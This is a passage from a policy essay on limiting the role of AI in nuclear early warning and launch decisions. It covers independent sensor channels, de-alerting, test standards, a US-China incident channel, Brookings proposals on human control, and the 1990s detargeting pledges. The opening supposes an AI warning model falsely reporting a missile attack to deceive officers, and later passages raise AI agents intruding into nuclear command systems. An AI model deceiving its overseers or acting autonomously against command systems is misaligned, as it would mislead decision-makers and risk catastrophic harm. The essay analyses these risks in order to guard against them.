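A government could also keep one warning channel free of AI. For example, satellite data might pass through a machine-learning model while radar data reaches officers through older, simpler software. If the model falsely reported an attack, whether by mistake or to deceive people, the radar would still show no missiles.

In the invented example used earlier for early warning, a false alarm got past both checks about once in 274 years with the original software, and once in 27 years with a better AI model behind both sensors. If the better model handled only the first sensor and the second stayed independent, a false alarm would get past both about once in 2,740 years. The government in this example would therefore be best protected against false alarms by using AI on one sensor and keeping it off the other.

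Keeping an old system as a channel alongside a new one would mostly take money and skill. The military would have to maintain the old system and keep training people to read it, even if the new one seemed better every year. A state could announce that it had such a channel without identifying it, though a rival would have to trust the claim.

An independent channel helps only if leaders wait for it. The European Leadership Network wants measures that give leaders more time for nuclear decisions, including de-alerting, which means changing missiles or procedures so that a launch takes longer. Kimball wants states to give up plans for prompt retaliation.

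A minimum decision time would quickly conflict with launch under attack. On the rough figures given earlier, an order to launch American ICBMs has to go out within about 23 minutes of a Russian ICBM launch, or about eight minutes of a launch from a nearby submarine. If leaders had to wait longer than that, the United States could not fire the missiles before the enemy's arrived. A milder rule could forbid any launch until two independent kinds of sensor had confirmed the attack. This would turn existing American practice into a promise and bar a president from launching before radar had confirmed the attack.

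Rivals could verify some kinds of de-alerting, but not a waiting rule. If a country stored its warheads away from its missiles, inspectors could confirm it, and putting the warheads back would take time and might be visible to satellites. This protects against every kind of false alarm, whether or not AI caused it, and doesn't require inspecting software. However, two countries that hurried to put their warheads back in a crisis could frighten each other into a war. American law also forbids lowering the alert level of the ICBM force, so Congress would have to agree.

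### Test standards

States could agree on how to test AI before using it for warning or advice. They might require retesting after every update, exercises with planted errors, and a record of how often people caught them. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points out that because of AI's commercial origins, companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public, so governments could cite them in an agreement more easily than the details of a classified program.

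Commercial tests, however, were not written for nuclear crises, and Shanahan has warned that no simulation fully captures such a crisis. A test could show that a model gives the same answer when someone rephrases the question, but not that it would be right about an attack unlike any in history. An enemy could also learn from a published standard what a system must be able to detect, and therefore what it might miss. States would probably publish the method and keep the thresholds and results secret, so a rival would know that there was a test but not whether the system had passed.

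### Reporting incidents, and the Brookings proposals

The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 has no means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, therefore thinks it is more useful to judge the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and helps them communicate. The European Leadership Network cites a European model, the Vienna Document, under which states exchange military information and announce major exercises in advance. The network suggests that states could similarly announce exercises involving autonomous systems.

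Just before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published more specific ideas in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both have taken part in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. Baptista and Chen (2026) describe what each of them wants in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

Sisson argues that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also proposes protection for energy, finance and health care, and a military hotline between the two countries for AI incidents. He wants the countries to define "meaningful human control" together so that they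 can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

The rule on cyberattacks addresses an indirect risk that the existing promises miss, that one country will mistake a break-in by the other's AI agent for the start of an attack. Violations of the rule would also be more visible than most, because the victim might detect the break-in. The victim couldn't tell whether a person had authorized it, but a government that blamed its AI would be admitting that it had broken the agreement, so it would have a reason to keep its agents under control.

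The hotline is less promising. Baptista and Chen cite Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States in February 2023. Freeman says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days" or longer. A false missile warning would leave only minutes to talk. A hotline would work better if the leaders authorized the officers who answer it to confirm simple facts without asking first, such as that no missiles had been launched. This would reveal few secrets, but Beijing would have to trust fairly junior officers to speak for it.

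Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China's foreign ministry has a department that handles both AI and nuclear arms control, but in Washington several agencies divide the subject, so it may even be unclear who would negotiate.

### What the detargeting promise achieved

In the 1990s, nuclear-armed states made unverifiable promises about the contents of their computers. In January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced in Moscow that the United States and Russia would stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other by the end of May. Britain and Russia made a similar arrangement that year, as did China and Russia, and the United States and China followed in 1998.

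To keep the promise, the United States removed the targets from some missiles' computers and aimed the others at the open ocean. Neither side could inspect the other's guidance systems, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The promise probably didn't slow a deliberate American launch, since a crew has to enter a plan number before any launch anyway.

The promise did have one practical benefit, because an American missile launched by accident would probably land in the sea. It is less clear whether the same was true of Russian missiles. Bruce Blair, whose timeline of a launch appears earlier, argued that a Russian missile fired by accident would switch back to its wartime target. Outsiders could not settle the question, although it determined whether the promise protected any Americans.

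Political support for the promise lasted. All five recognized nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, in the same statement that said a nuclear war must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The promise helped mark the end of the Cold War, but it didn't lead to a verified agreement to take missiles off alert. It may also have made people feel safer than they were, since Clinton often told audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at American children.

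The promises on human control could easily end up like the detargeting pledges. Governments may repeat them for decades because they give up nothing by doing so, while the underlying systems change. On the direct path, though, the promises may be worth somewhat more than detargeting was. A crew can retarget a missile in minutes, but an automatic launch system takes years to build and involves many people, any of whom might object or talk. The comparison is less encouraging on the indirect path, because a staff officer can start to rely on an AI's summaries even faster than a crew can retarget a missile.

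### The case against precise rules

Governments have serious reasons to keep their promises vague. A list of the steps that use AI would show an enemy where corrupted data might do the most harm. If a government published a waiting time before launch, an enemy would know how long it had to destroy the missiles. Precise rules might also rule out useful tools. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* identifies opportunities for AI in planning and predictive maintenance, and New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that AI could help a president with only minutes to decide. The AI might estimate the military effects and civilian deaths of several strikes more carefully than is possible today.

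Secrecy is a good reason to withhold diagrams and thresholds, but a weaker reason to withhold what a person in the loop must be able to do. A rule such as "officers must see the radar data separately" reveals very little about the radar. France has published its controls without obvious harm. A state can also apply its most detailed rules in secret, as the United States did with its fail-safe reviews, and still gain most of the safety, losing only the chance to reassure others.

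The worry that restrictions would rule out useful tools applies mainly to broad bans. None of the proposals would stop a government from using AI to predict when a part will fail, and the warning example shows that an independent channel can make AI more valuable. AI advice to a president is harder to judge. A program that estimates casualties could prevent a terrible choice, but like other AI advice, it is easier to justify if planners run it in peacetime and check the results.

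Some critics think that any agreement with China would be pointless. NIPP (2026), an American defense think tank, argues that the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed the rules, so China would catch up while other countries slowed down. This would matter a great deal if the rules gave up a military advantage. But the United States would benefit from an independent warning channel or a fail-safe review even if China cheated, because an American president who acted on a false alarm would start a nuclear war either way. NIPP also considers it a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapons. That is a sound objection to limits on AI in general, but the nuclear proposals limit particular uses.

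Another objection is that AI changes too fast for any rule to last. Perry World House replies that militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would govern capabilities that take years to settle. This reply applies better to a satellite warning system than to a chatbot on an officer's computer. Rules that name a type of model would soon be out of date, but a rule that two warnings must not depend on the same software would still make sense if the software changed completely.
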